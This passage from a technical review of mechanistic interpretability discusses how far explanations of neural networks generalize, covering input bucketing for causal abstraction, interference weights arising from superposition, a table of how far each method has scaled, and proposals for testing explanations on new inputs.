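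The guarantee helps protect against results that depend on which examples happened to be chosen, but it provides little assurance about new kinds of input. It also cannot show that a circuit is correct, because a method that returned the same wrong circuit every time would satisfy it.

### Finding the inputs that an explanation covers

Researchers can also accept that an explanation is limited and look for its limits. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, do this for causal abstraction:

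1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. For every pair of inputs, carry out the interchange intervention in both directions. Link the two inputs if the network gives the predicted output both times.
3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. According to the proposed algorithm, the model first finds the relevant statement's position and then retrieves the answer from that statement. The researchers tested this by patching the residual stream at the last token in layer 15, and only 24% of pairs were linked.

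The algorithm worked mainly for questions about the first three statements and the last one, and failed mainly for those in between. When the researchers used this pattern to select new inputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90%. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised it to 98%. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by hand, so the experiment confirms that the method can find a known limit.

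Dividing the inputs can also make a poor explanation look good. Li and colleagues tested an alignment in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so even a patch with no effect would pass. The result for Gemma is more informative because the group contains four positions, and swapping them should change the answer.

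The division can also show what an explanation is missing. In a GPT-2 model trained to compute (A AND B) OR C, one location seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78, but this explanation worked mainly on inputs where A AND B was false. The answer on those inputs is C, which suggested that the location held only C and that A AND B was a separate variable. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula.

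### Interference weights

Some connections in a network's weights can be meaningless, even though the weights are the same for every input. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart, and reads them back with the same directions. The weight from each feature to its own readout is 1, and the weight to each of the other two readouts is −0.5. The first readout is therefore ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃).

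Based on the weights, the second feature appears to suppress the first, with an interaction of I = 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. If the two features never occur together, this interaction never happens. When only the first is active, its readout is 1 and the others are 0, as they should be.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term interference weights for connections that are a side effect of superposition and that do not improve the network's performance and can make it worse. In one of the paper's toy models, features came from two sets that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative, so ignoring small weights would not remove all the interference.

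The note is informal, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They report that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for developing attribution graphs, which explains why each graph covers only one prompt. The graphs omit features that are inactive on that prompt, so they also omit the connections from those features.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse.

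Connections can also cancel each other out. One feature responds to new lines, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second route, through attention, contributes almost exactly the opposite at each position, so their sum is nearly constant. Looking at either set of weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature depends on where a token is.

Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens of text to estimate how much each connection affects the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. But multiplying out the connections had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. The researchers suspect that choosing better units would help more than ranking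 these weights better.

Other weight-based methods also rely on data, some to find the features that a bilinear layer connects and others to learn parameter components. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between parameter components.

Weights alone therefore do not show which of the network's possible interactions matter in practice. Which ones matter also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An explanation of ordinary behaviour could leave out a connection between features that never occur together, but a search for such attacks should include it.

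### How far each approach has scaled

Methods that aim to cover all inputs have mostly been tried on smaller models. The table gives the largest published examples for each approach, although larger ones may exist.

| Approach | What it aims to explain | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A set of prompts | LLaMA-13B | Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026 |
| Circuit discovery with masks over connections | A task's dataset | CodeLlama-13B | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
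| Causal abstraction | A task and its counterfactuals | Llama-3.1-8B | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not published | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Masks over weights or neurons | A task's dataset | BERT | Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021 |
| Weight-sparse training | A task's dataset | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Gao and colleagues, 2025 |
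| Gradient routing | A chosen kind of data | 700 million parameters | Cloud and colleagues, 2024 |
| Bilinear layers | All inputs to a layer | 335 million parameters | Pearce and colleagues, 2024 |
| Sparse factoring of weights | All inputs to a matrix | One matrix in Qwen3.5-27B; all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small | Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026 |
| All connections between features | The whole network | 2.9 million parameters | Turner and colleagues, 2026 |
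| Parameter decomposition | The whole network | One matrix in Qwen-3-8B; all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small | Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026 |

The entries for the two Qwen models each concern a single matrix, so they are less impressive than the model sizes suggest. The larger models in the other rows had fairly simple tasks, such as evaluating short logical expressions in the case of CodeLlama-13B. Model size therefore indicates whether a method is feasible to run on a large model, but not whether it can explain most of what the model does.

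### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The most direct test of whether an explanation generalizes is to use it to predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to build it. Researchers should state beforehand which inputs the explanation covers. Otherwise, they can dismiss any failure as outside its scope.

New examples from the same template are a weak test of an explanation. Li and colleagues' classifiers have passed this test, but a harder one would be to change the wording, the number of statements or the subject and check whether the same limits hold. For circuits, researchers could search for the circuit using common words, then test it on rare words and on another template. Explanations should also predict mistakes, because one that predicts only correct answers is hard to distinguish from the assumption that the model is good at the task. Gao and colleagues, for example,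 predicted from a small circuit that their model would misread long nested lists.

Unlike the others, weight-based explanations can be tested on features that never occur together in the data. Researchers could choose two such features, calculate their interaction from the weights, and construct an input that activates both. In the example with three features, the weights predict that both readouts will fall from 1 to 0.5, which an explanation based only on the original data gives no reason to expect. If such predictions were usually right in a language model, that would be good evidence that the explanation holds beyond the data used to build it.
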